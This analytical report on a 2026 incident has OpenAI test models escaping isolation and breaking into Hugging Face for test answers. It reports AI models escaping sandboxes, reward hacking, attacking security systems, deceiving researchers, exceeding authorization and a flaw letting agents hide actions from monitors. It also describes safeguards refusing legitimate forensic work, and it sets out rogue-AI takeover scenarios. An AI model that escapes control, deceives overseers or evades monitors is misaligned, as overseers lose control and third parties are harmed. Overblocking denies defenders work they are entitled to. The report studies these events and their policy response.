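In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of its usual safeguards turned off, when the models got onto the internet from computers that were supposed to be isolated from it. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then into the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently looking for answers to the test.

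Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose AI was behind it. OpenAI traced it to its own test four days later and said so publicly on 21 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the attack a "warning shot", though the damage was small for a disaster. The intruders reached some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no tampering with its public models.

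If the pattern in the twelve earlier cases holds, the attack should have led to more use of AI and only brief restraint. This is because AI offers some protection against the kind of harm it causes, at least in computer security, and giving it up would help attackers.

### How Hugging Face investigated the attack

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a language model that sorts the company's security alerts helped to flag the break-in. Staff then used AI agents to analyze the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events. The agents put the events in order, listed the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

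The first attempt at this analysis failed because the staff sent the log to leading commercial models, which run on their developers' servers, and the developers' safeguards blocked the requests for containing real attack commands. The safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that the model that failed came from one of the leading American developers.

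Hugging Face advises other companies to prepare for an attack by choosing and testing a capable model that they can run themselves. This is protective demand for wider use of AI. The company first tried frontier models, which were more capable but refused the material, so the investigators used GLM 5.2 instead.

However, reading a log after an attack is easier than keeping an intruder out, and this attack spread through several of Hugging Face's systems over a weekend before the company stopped it. Much of the repair involved no AI. Engineers closed the flaws that had let the attacker in, rebuilt machines, replaced credentials and arranged for serious alerts to reach a person within minutes on any day of the week. The episode is good evidence that AI speeds up an investigation, but it provides little evidence about whether a better AI defender would have stopped the attack.

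Smaller companies may find the advice hard to follow. One commenter on the disclosure asked whether a business with few AI chips could analyse such an attack. Another replied that GLM 5.2 would run on four Sparks, small Nvidia computers for AI work, but offered no test results.

### Looser limits for some users, tighter limits for the rest

The blocked requests gave people who want looser safeguards a strong example. Hugging Face passed its complaint on to the models' developers, but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures". A model that will analyse attack commands for an investigator may also help whoever wrote them.

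OpenAI responded by handling defenders' access separately. On 1 September it announced that its new model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under the company's safety rules. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this means Astra, with the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A small group of testers would get its advanced security functions first, and other defenders would follow through Daybreak Blue, part of OpenAI's access programme. OpenAI put the rest of the model on general sale. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organizations got Astra on 3 September and that paying ChatGPT customers were to follow within days.

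Ordinary customers got a stricter model. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI accepts that its checks will also block some legitimate security work (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). A security team outside the programme was therefore probably more likely to have its requests refused in September than Hugging Face had been in July. OpenAI said the checks caused more friction than it ultimately intended and that it would relax them as it adjusted them.

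*Path to Astra* does not say how many organizations have joined the programme. The programme shows that OpenAI was willing to supply defenders with stronger AI. Showing that the attack led more defenders to want it would require membership numbers from before and after July.

### Security sales and AI revenue after July

CrowdStrike's sales are a rough indicator of whether companies bought more protection after the attack. The company, which also advised OpenAI on its investigation, added $419 million in recurring revenue in the October 2026 quarter, 58% more than a year earlier. The attack may explain only a small part of that growth, because additions had already risen 51% in the previous quarter, which ended only two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. If growth had stayed at 51%, CrowdStrike would have added about $399 million in the October quarter, so the actual figure was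 about 5% higher.

That excess is an estimate of the combined effect of the changes in the summer and autumn, and the attack was only one of them. Even the growth that Kurtz attributed to worry about AI security could be partly due to Anthropic's accidents or Astra's hacking ability. One company's results can also reflect a good product or a rival's mistakes, and one quarter is too short to tell whether customers were only buying a little earlier than planned.

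The revenue of AI developers is a much worse guide. It was rising before July, and OpenAI gave customers new reasons to spend afterwards by releasing GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian-language report, says that the November model scored 5.2% better than its predecessor on a test of professional tasks at less than a third of the cost. A company that wants cheaper spreadsheets would buy it regardless of the Hugging Face attack, but the revenue total doesn't separate that company from one that buys AI to guard its network.

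Demand for AI protection can also be entirely absent from developers' revenue. When Hugging Face downloaded GLM 5.2 and ran it on its own machines, it paid no American developer for the analysis. If many companies followed Hugging Face's advice, more of them would depend on AI for protection, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue would hardly change.

Share prices are also difficult to use here. The event study that found gains for security companies after breaches covered only the two days around each announcement. In July and August 2026, frightening announcements came so close together that it is hard to say what caused any longer movement in prices. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July. Anthropic disclosed accidents of its own on 30 July, a British government institute reported another on 4 August, and OpenAI warned about Astra on 7 August.

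In November, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, although it had put off its stock market listing until the next year, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). This is weak evidence of how the attack affected investors' views of the company, because they were also judging its new models and sales.

### OpenAI's first pause

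On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the system that runs its models' code during training, then restored it with tighter limits. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced this pause on 18 August, after it had ended. The largest planned run was still on hold then, and OpenAI restarted it on 28 August. That hold lasted at most 39 days, assuming it did not begin before the shutdown. Some smaller experimental runs were still waiting on 1 September.

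Much of OpenAI's work continued during the pause, including smaller training runs and work on products for customers, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company's researchers were also relying more on AI. Before June 2026, AI agents ran for fewer hours in total than the research staff worked, but by mid-August they were doing 3.1 working days for every day of human work. Experiments per active researcher reached their highest level since January 2025 in August, during the restrictions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which gives these figures, warns that AI progress probably isn't speeding up as much as they suggest.

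The same post reports how OpenAI's allocation of AI chips changed after it restricted its strongest model. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level and limited it to more secure computers. In the following week, the AI chips allocated to Astra models for reinforcement learning fell by a further 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. This offset about 85% of the fall.

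These figures are enough to work out how the chips were divided. Let A be the Astra models' share of 100 chips before the new limits. The gain in other models equals 85% of Astra's loss, so

0.172(100 − A) = 0.85 × 0.592A

which gives an A of about 25.5.

| | Before 7 August | The week after |
|---|---|---|
| Astra models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

Total chip use in these workloads fell by only about 2%. The limits did hold back work on the most capable models, but researchers found other uses for most of the freed chips. OpenAI says this is because computing power is too valuable to leave idle. The data cover one week at one company, and chips moved to weaker models may have produced less useful research. Still, counting paused runs would overstate how much training stopped.

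The August measures are also hard to attribute to the attack alone. OpenAI cites both the attack and the test results for Astra, which had played no part in it. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company insisted that it would have tightened its standards anyway as models improved. The shutdown of 20 July clearly followed from the attack, but the limits of 7 August followed from the test results and would probably have been imposed without the attack.

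### More AI to watch AI

OpenAI also responded by running more AI. It had already used AI systems to monitor some of its models for dangerous behaviour, but not in every test. After the attack it required such monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It estimates that the monitoring needs roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The company expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models.

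Here the protective demand comes from the company that caused the harm, and most of it is for wider use of existing safeguards. OpenAI says later tests suggest that the safeguards already on its public products would have prevented the attack. If that is right, it needed to apply them to its internal tests, not build a stronger model. However, OpenAI made the mistake and also chose the tests that support this claim.

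OpenAI also has an argument for greater capability. *Research acceleration* says that more capable systems could help defend against dangerous AI agents and that AI researchers could work on safety. It adds that these benefits don't necessarily justify moving rapidly to AI that improves itself, because nobody yet knows how to do that safely.

OpenAI could claim that Astra, the stronger model, was also the safer one. It built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had gone wrong in July and checked whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI released Astra as a better-behaved replacement 44 days after admitting its part in the attack, much as hospitals replaced their CT scanners with models that gave lower doses.

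### The second pause and the cancelled model

The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, behaved worse, and in late September OpenAI held back its planned October release. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers during testing and had gone beyond the tasks they set. OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization". The company cancelled the model because of the model's conduct, though the July attack may have contributed indirectly, since it had led OpenAI to test for this kind of behaviour.

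OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October, so customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned for a new Astra. The new model was more capable than the one already on sale. It reached the Critical level for hacking, and was the first model OpenAI had released to the public with a "High" rating for its ability to speed up the development of new AI, according to InfoCity. OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters at the same time.

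In September, in a separate accident, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access and reach another company's chatbot. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI halted training again, suspending reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, until 1 October. Training resumed without internet access, and OpenAI said it would keep the block until it judged its safeguards adequate.

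OpenAI used AI heavily to decide whether it could restart training. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its training systems, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still gave models limited internet access. The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses, and its maintainers have released repaired versions. This work gave other companies some protection, and it would have been harder without AI that was good at breaking in.

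In October, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study the risks of AI systems, said they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected the safeguards on its products, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had not verified the fixes. By then OpenAI had also told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

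### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic also paused work in response to its own accidents. On 30 July it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had got into real computer systems during tests, because an outside company had set up the test environment wrongly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds a fourth case, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions online.

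Anthropic paused outside tests of the hacking ability of unreleased models for several weeks, and its own tests for a shorter time. Reuters reported on 31 August that the outside tests had resumed with new safeguards. The company also paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the beginning of September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), but some high-risk parts were still on hold pending staff review or better monitoring.

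Anthropic's safety checks before release had not shown how badly its models would behave. Anthropic gives this unsolved problem as one reason it supports a coordinated and verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI.

Neither company could rely on its rivals to wait. In Tan's model, a developer that loses confidence in its own safety slows down. Both companies did so for a few weeks, then started again when they judged their safeguards good enough. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's planned stock market debut, and Bloomberg describes the two as competing fiercely for business customers. Commercial competition would explain why they restarted so quickly, even if neither believed that defence required more capable AI.

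### Governments

American officials mostly investigated and asked for promises. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the attack in September. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it.

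On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and carries no legal penalty for a company that breaks its promises. That month the United States and China also agreed to hold talks on AI.

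New York's RAISE Act, a binding law that requires developers of frontier models to register, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), the state had settled the law by April 2026. That was three months before the attack, so the law can't count as a response to it.

The restrictions that stopped work in 2026 came from the developers. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about Astra's delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Because the companies imposed the pauses themselves, they could decide when to end them. OpenAI has asked for some binding rules, such as a requirement that developers publicly track how far AI has taken over their research, but this requirement would make the work visible without limiting it.

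### What rose, what stopped and for how long

The table keeps wider use of AI apart from greater capability, and notes where something other than the attack was the main cause.

| Response | Direction | How long | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wider use** | | | |
| AI for investigating attacks at Hugging Face | Rose | Hugging Face plans to keep investing | The attack |
| AI monitoring of OpenAI's models | Rose | Since the summer, with no planned end | The attack and Astra's test results |
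| Use of AI agents by OpenAI's researchers | Rose | Throughout 2026 | Better agents, already rising |
| CrowdStrike's new sales | Rose, about 5% above the earlier growth rate | One quarter so far | Unclear |
| Astra's advanced security functions for ordinary customers | Restrained | Since September, with no fixed end | Astra's test results |
| **Greater capability** | | | |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Restrained | Two weeks | The attack |
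| OpenAI's largest training run | Restrained | At most 39 days, to 28 August | The attack and Astra's test results |
| Anthropic's riskier reinforcement learning | Restrained | Several weeks, longer for some parts | Anthropic's own accidents |
| OpenAI's frontier training and internal use | Restrained | 11 days, to 1 October | The September accident |
| Internet access during OpenAI's frontier training | Restrained | Since 1 October, until OpenAI judges its safeguards adequate | Repeated escapes |
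| GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | A stronger model than GPT-6 Astra followed on 17 November | Its own test results |
| Release of more capable OpenAI models | Rose | September and November | Mainly plans and competition that predate the attack |

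## Would an AI catastrophe be answered with more capable AI?

Nobody died in the Hugging Face attack, so the short pauses and extra monitoring that followed are weak evidence of what would happen after an AI disaster that killed thousands of people. Researchers and campaigners have debated that question for years, mostly on web forums and through historical analogies. Some expect developers to use such a disaster to argue for stronger AI, some expect governments to curb AI research, and others think the outcome depends on what people prepare beforehand.

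### The case that people would ask for stronger AI

*Will there be warning shots?* imagines a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon that kills a large part of the population. Developers might respond that the danger was always AI in the wrong hands, and that governments must let them hurry to build a better AI for pandemic defence. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, they might say that a smarter model would have seen through the trick. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that this may be too cynical. But each reply would be hard to dismiss because it would contain some truth. GPT-6 Astra, for example, refused far more attempts to trick it into helping with hacking than the model before it, although this may be due more to tighter safeguards than to greater ability.

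Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that an AI disaster would persuade people of their main conclusion, that nobody should build superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than people at almost everything. They think humanity would lose to such a system at the first attempt, so any disaster that people can learn from will involve a much weaker AI, and people may fix its faults and carry on. They do see one hopeful precedent. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could use a minor AI disaster in the same way.

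Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, had earlier based a similar argument on COVID-19. In early 2021 he advised people worried about AI to do all they could to improve governments' handling of biological risks, as practice. He thought a ban on gain-of-function research should have been easy to win, because no large industry depended on it. AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the case for expecting catastrophe is more abstract. Since campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing" on the easier problem, he expected them to fail on AI too.

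He wrote before the United States moved to restrict such research, so "nothing" is now too strong. In the discussion of *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, one reader listed dangers that governments had acted on forcefully, including terrorism after 2001, the Y2K computer bug, and the former Soviet weapons that the United States paid to secure and dismantle. Another reader replied that AI is a much harder problem than these, so governments would have to do better than they ever have.

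Soares's example also falls short of showing that a disaster leads to stronger AI. Governments failed to restrain virus research for years, but they did not respond to COVID-19 by rushing to make more dangerous viruses. They did not buy much protection either. American lawmakers dropped $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from one of President Biden's spending plans. If AI followed this precedent, development would continue at the pace that competition and profit already set.

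### The case that governments would curb research

In the LessWrong post *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, the pseudonymous lc (2022) argued from the accident at Three Mile Island that an AI disaster would lead to restrictions on AI research rather than more capable AI. Nobody can show that the accident killed anyone, yet in lc's account it allowed activists to win such heavy regulation that new American reactors became too expensive to build. In lc's view, COVID-19 had no comparable effect because most people saw it as a natural event, whereas they could blame a company for an AI disaster. lc expected politicians to compete to condemn the company, the company to close its AI research at the very least, and Congress to create a regulator like the one that approves medicines.

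Three Mile Island is a weaker precedent than this suggests, because American reactor construction was already in trouble. One reader also pointed out that a country can prevent meltdowns at home by banning its own reactors, whereas AI built abroad could still harm it. Another reader expected an AI disaster to shut down the most advanced projects for a while, and new ones to start in other countries or in secret. AGI would then arrive somewhat later, but its makers would be less likely to be able to control it.

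Whether rules could prevent that depends partly on hardware. One reader commenting on *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* wrote that if anyone could build AGI on an old laptop, a ban would work about as well as past bans on strong encryption, which millions of people now use every day. But if AGI required specialized chips that only very large companies could afford, the reader argued, regulation could be as effective as it has been against new American nuclear reactors.

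lc's other comparison, with the American response to 11 September, may even support the opposite conclusion. lc expects a crackdown on AI companies along with new security agencies and far larger intelligence budgets. Those agencies would be eager customers for AI. A commenter noted that campaigns against nuclear power restricted civilian plants and left the military largely alone, and imagined the public losing the right to buy powerful chips while AI laboratories carried on. Wider use could then fall while capability kept rising.

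### Preparing to use an accident

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) describe four ways humanity might survive AI, one of which is a worldwide ban on research into extremely powerful systems. They think such a ban is hard to win because every country would have to agree to it, even though each would gain from advanced AI. They propose using any accident that occurs to campaign for a ban.

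Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that an accident will prompt a ban in time. If an AI system killed a few people, those who profit from it could call the failure a fixable glitch. If it nearly destroyed humanity, a ban might come too late. A dangerous system might also behave well until it was strong enough to win, so there would be no earlier accident to prompt a ban. They would rather rely on anger about rapid job losses, which are harder to dismiss as a glitch and could unite trade unions across borders.

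In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues say they know of no good example of labour unrest that led to a permanent ban on automation. The Luddites, English textile workers who opposed new machines, failed. Their closest example of a success is New Jersey, which still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. They add that unrest in Europe could produce a European ban without affecting the United States or China, and that countries without a ban would grow faster. An accident would have the same limited effect if it were confined to one country, but might not if it hurt several powerful countries at once.

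The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in a reply to Cappelen and colleagues, explains why an accident may still work better than calm reflection. Suppose, to use invented figures, that each new AI model adds a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. An official judging one model at a time could reasonably approve each, because the benefits are large and the added risk is tiny. After 100 approvals, the chance of catastrophe is about 9.5%. An accident could force officials to consider the whole series. But she thinks accidents work best against sudden dangers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks held less and less cash in reserve, but while they could still borrow from one another, no failure was bad enough to bring stricter rules.

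People also need to understand an accident before they can act on it. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, imagines an AI that runs intensive care machines and decides that letting patients die would reduce costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad software update. By the time investigators find the cause, most people have settled on an explanation or stopped following the story. Elmore concludes that a disaster leads to action only if people already know what such an event would mean, recognize it quickly and know what to do next.

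*Preparing for a warning shot* explains why campaigners still hope an incident would give them an opening. Governments are often bad at acting on dangers that have not yet done harm, and after an incident campaigners can ask them to respond to an actual failure rather than a forecast. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* is less hopeful, because political groups that get their news from different sources may not agree about what happened.

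### Eight conditions for a disaster to bring restraint

In 2026, some advocates of an immediate halt to the development of stronger AI drew up eight conditions that a warning shot must meet to lead to effective limits:

1. It is likely enough to happen at all.
2. It comes while there is still time to act.
3. It makes a strong impression on people.
4. It happens suddenly, so that people don't get used to the harm as it grows.
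5. It surprises people who had doubted the danger.
6. People believe that AI caused it, whether or not they are right.
7. It makes them hostile to further AI development (backlash).
8. A workable policy is ready, with advocates who are in a position to promote it.

If the eight conditions were independent and each had an 80% chance of holding, the chance of all eight holding would be about 17%. The real chance could be higher because some conditions tend to hold together, as when a sudden disaster is also more likely to make a strong impression. But more harm can make other conditions harder to meet. A terrible pandemic would make a strong impression on everyone but might leave governments too busy to regulate AI in time.

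The backlash condition matters most here because a disaster can meet the first six conditions and still increase demand for protective AI. This condition fails when people conclude that the remedy is more AI. They may be frightened, certain that AI was involved and determined to act, but still put their effort into AI that defends them.

The advocates of a halt think an AI-assisted pandemic would easily meet the conditions of suddenness, surprise and strong impression, but probably not those of blame and backlash. Scientists still disagree about where some past pandemics began. Proving that AI had helped make a virus would be even harder, because the virus might carry no sign of it. A developer's records could reveal the attacker's questions, but the developer might not have kept them or might prefer to hide them, and the attacker could spread the questions over several models and accounts.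 Even if investigators established the cause, AI would probably also be helping doctors fight the disease.

They consider several military uses and expect little backlash from any of them. About 80,000 American personnel reportedly use the Maven Smart System, which applies AI to images and other data to find targets. It has spread gradually since 2017, without any single event to alarm the public. Armed robots controlling a crowd at home would be far more shocking, but people might blame the police or the robot's manufacturer instead of AI developers. In war, robots can replace soldiers. Ukraine's General Staff credits them with reducing casualties by up to 30%, which would lead other countries to want them too. If AI-written software let one drone defeat ten others, the armed forces would probably want more of it.

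People would more readily blame AI for a cyberattack on essential services, since AI help in such attacks is now common enough to expect. These attacks also affect daily life. In 2021 criminals attacked the business systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier. They never reached its control systems, but the company shut down the pipeline, which led to shortages and panic buying. People have heard warnings about cyberattacks for years, though, and might not be surprised by one. The advocates expect any backlash to turn into demand for defensive AI, as in Anthropic's response to the 2025 espionage campaign. They concede that if the damage continued, people might eventually stop believing that AI could protect them and turn against its development.

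These verdicts are judgments, and people who want an immediate halt have a reason to stress the problems with waiting for a disaster. The verdicts also don't cover a rogue AI that had escaped its developer, which would probably meet the condition of blame more easily than a pandemic would.

### What surveys and experiments show

There is little direct evidence on how AI incidents change public support for limits. Several American polls from before the Hugging Face attack show that support for rules was already high. In February 2026, Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that voters preferred rules even if the United States might lose its lead in AI. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported that in May, 40% of registered voters thought it extremely urgent for the federal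 government to address AI regulation and another 37% thought it very urgent.

But AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that most preferred measures for using AI safely to either an outright ban or no rules. None of these polls can show how an incident changes opinion, because that would require asking the same questions before and after it.

In an experiment described in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), people who had read about deceptive uses of AI in elections were significantly more likely than a control group to support a complete stop to AI development and use, and more willing to put safety ahead of innovation. They responded this way even though the harm was modest and had nothing to do with AI escaping control. However, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats in the control group also supported a ban. Agreeing with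 a ban in a survey doesn't require giving up AI, and many who did so may have gone on using it.

The research firm Engagious ran focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to react to messages as they heard them. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the July script argued AI could cause a catastrophe, citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face attack, and Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified.

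The firm also changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, and focus groups are too small to show how the whole country would react. But even before the attack, participants in July had supported all six proposed policies, including government testing and an emergency off switch, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The attack made the danger more believable, but these policies would leave developers free to build stronger AI. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement.

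The groups also heard a script in favour of AI and disbelieved much of what it promised about health, food and the economy. Engagious does not report testing the claim that only stronger AI can stop the next attack. That is the claim developers would be most likely to make after a disaster, so the groups' doubts about the other promises are little guide to how persuasive it would be.

### Four disasters compared

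Of four hypothetical disasters, an attack on power and water supplies seems the most likely to lead to more capable AI, and an AI system's escape from a well-known developer the least likely. The table applies the five questions from the earlier cases to frontier AI in each scenario.

| | Pandemic made with AI's help | Attack on power and water | Military targeting error | Escaped system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
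| Does AI protect against this harm? | Partly | Partly | Perhaps, if newer systems err less | Only while the system is at large |
| Cost of doing without stronger AI | Moderate | High, if attackers have it | High in wartime | Low for an unreleased model |
| Likely blame | Terrorists or nature | Attackers | Commanders, crew or supplier | The developer |
| Who decides | Health agencies and governments | Utilities and governments | Armed forces | Governments and developers |
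| Does a rival gain from restraint? | Possibly | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it keeps building |

### A pandemic made with AI's help

Suppose terrorists use an open-weight model to help them make a virus that kills two million people. In the first weeks, doctors would know only that a new disease was spreading. They would quickly expand their use of AI to track the outbreak, read scans and design vaccines, and the outbreak would not yet give anyone a reason to restrain frontier AI.

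Evidence of AI's role in the pandemic might emerge months later, perhaps from a computer that police had seized. By then hospitals and vaccine makers would depend on AI, and developers could cite a vaccine developed with AI when arguing for stronger biological models. Governments would probably restrict what the public could ask such models about viruses, and might limit new open-weight releases. They could do both while paying developers to build stronger systems for approved scientists. After the pandemic, hospitals would keep the uses of AI that had worked about as well as the old methods, as employers kept remote work after COVID-19.

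This forecast assumes that proof of AI's role in the attack emerges late. If police found the terrorists' exchanges with the model within days, the public would learn of that role while people were still dying and before AI had helped cure anyone. Governments might then stop the development of models with similar abilities, at least until AI contributed to a treatment that developers could cite in their defense. Even if AI designed a vaccine quickly, slow trials and production would delay that defense.

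### An attack on power and water

Suppose criminals use AI agents to cut off electricity and water to ten million people for two weeks in winter, and several hundred die. Engineers would disconnect equipment and run what they could by hand, so some automation would stop at once. Utilities elsewhere would look for protection. Within a year, governments would probably pay for defensive AI at small water and power companies, along with manual switches and other measures that need no AI.

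Developers would have their best opportunity to argue for more capable AI after an attack that used AI, because restricting the defenders' models would not take away the attackers' AI. If a foreign state were responsible, Tan's saviour premium would also influence officials who thought their own country's AI was safer than the attacker's.

The response after that would depend on how people judged the defence. Suppose 100 serious attempts a year cause ten blackouts. Defensive AI then halves the success rate from 10% to 5%, but attempts rise to 400. The country then has 20 blackouts a year instead of the 40 it would have had without the defence. Voters would see only that blackouts had doubled. They might demand stronger AI, as the Cañete cotton growers turned to stronger poisons, or decide that AI defence had failed.

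The forecast that a catastrophe would lead to more capable AI therefore depends on people believing that AI defence works. If they stopped believing this, they would be more likely to isolate equipment from the internet and limit the models that attackers could get. Even then, a government that feared a foreign state would find it hard to stop developing stronger AI for its own armed forces.

### A military targeting error

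In the third case, an AI targeting system mistakes a passenger ferry for a warship, and a navy sinks the ferry with 600 people on board. The navy would probably suspend the system within days. But much of the evidence would be secret, and the public might hear mostly about the crew that approved the strike or the faulty data behind it.

An inquiry over the following year might require more human checks, which would restrict some uses. It could also recommend a more accurate system, as hospitals replaced their CT scanners after the overdoses. If newer models made fewer such mistakes, the ferry incident would be a reason to buy them. Commanders would also cite the speed AI gives them. According to one account of Maven, language models made choosing targets five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image-analysis AI. A country at war would be especially reluctant to give up that speed.

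In the longer run, use would probably widen again, and the armed forces would keep paying for greater capability because they would assume that rivals were keeping their own systems. A failure that frightened both sides could lead to some limits. For example, if two nuclear powers came close to war because their systems had misread each other, they might agree to keep AI out of certain decisions. Like the hotline and the test ban that followed the Cuban missile crisis, such an agreement could reduce a shared danger while leaving both sides free to build stronger systems.

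### A rogue system from a known developer

Finally, suppose a new model escapes from a leading American developer, copies itself to thousands of computers and disrupts hospitals and food deliveries. About 10,000 people die before engineers remove the last copy. This disaster best suits lc's argument because everyone would know which company to blame. The developer would shut down its strongest systems at once, and the government would probably order its competitors to pause as well. OpenAI stopped some training for weeks after an attack that killed nobody, so a pause after this disaster would probably be much longer.

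One forum user considered an even worse case, an unmistakable AI catastrophe that immediately killed at least a million people in or near the developed world. The user guessed there was a more than 75% chance that nearly all seriously dangerous AI work would stop for at least a month, and a more than 50% chance that it would stop for a year. The user warned that these guesses were not well informed, and did not estimate how much longer than a year a halt might last.

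An AI catastrophe would probably disrupt ordinary use of AI less than frontier research. Some customers would leave the company responsible, but they could often switch to another supplier, and a business that used an older model to draft letters would have little reason to stop. Lawsuits could slow development more, as the risk of being sued did with medical implants, and an AI developer's investors might become cautious after a disaster that killed 10,000 people.

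The pause would come under pressure once foreign developers began to catch up. If the nearest rival were six months behind and kept working at the same speed, a one-year halt would leave the United States six months behind. American developers could also argue that only the company that lost control had been careless. An agreement with the rival could remove much of that pressure, and it would be easier to reach if the disaster had also killed people in the rival's country.

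The forecast of restraint depends most on engineers having removed the system. If copies were still active, giving up AI would leave people with less protection against them, and officials might see an AI that could hunt them down as their best chance. They could forbid every company to release new models while ordering the best developers to build a stronger one for the search, using computers and staff that the ban had left idle.
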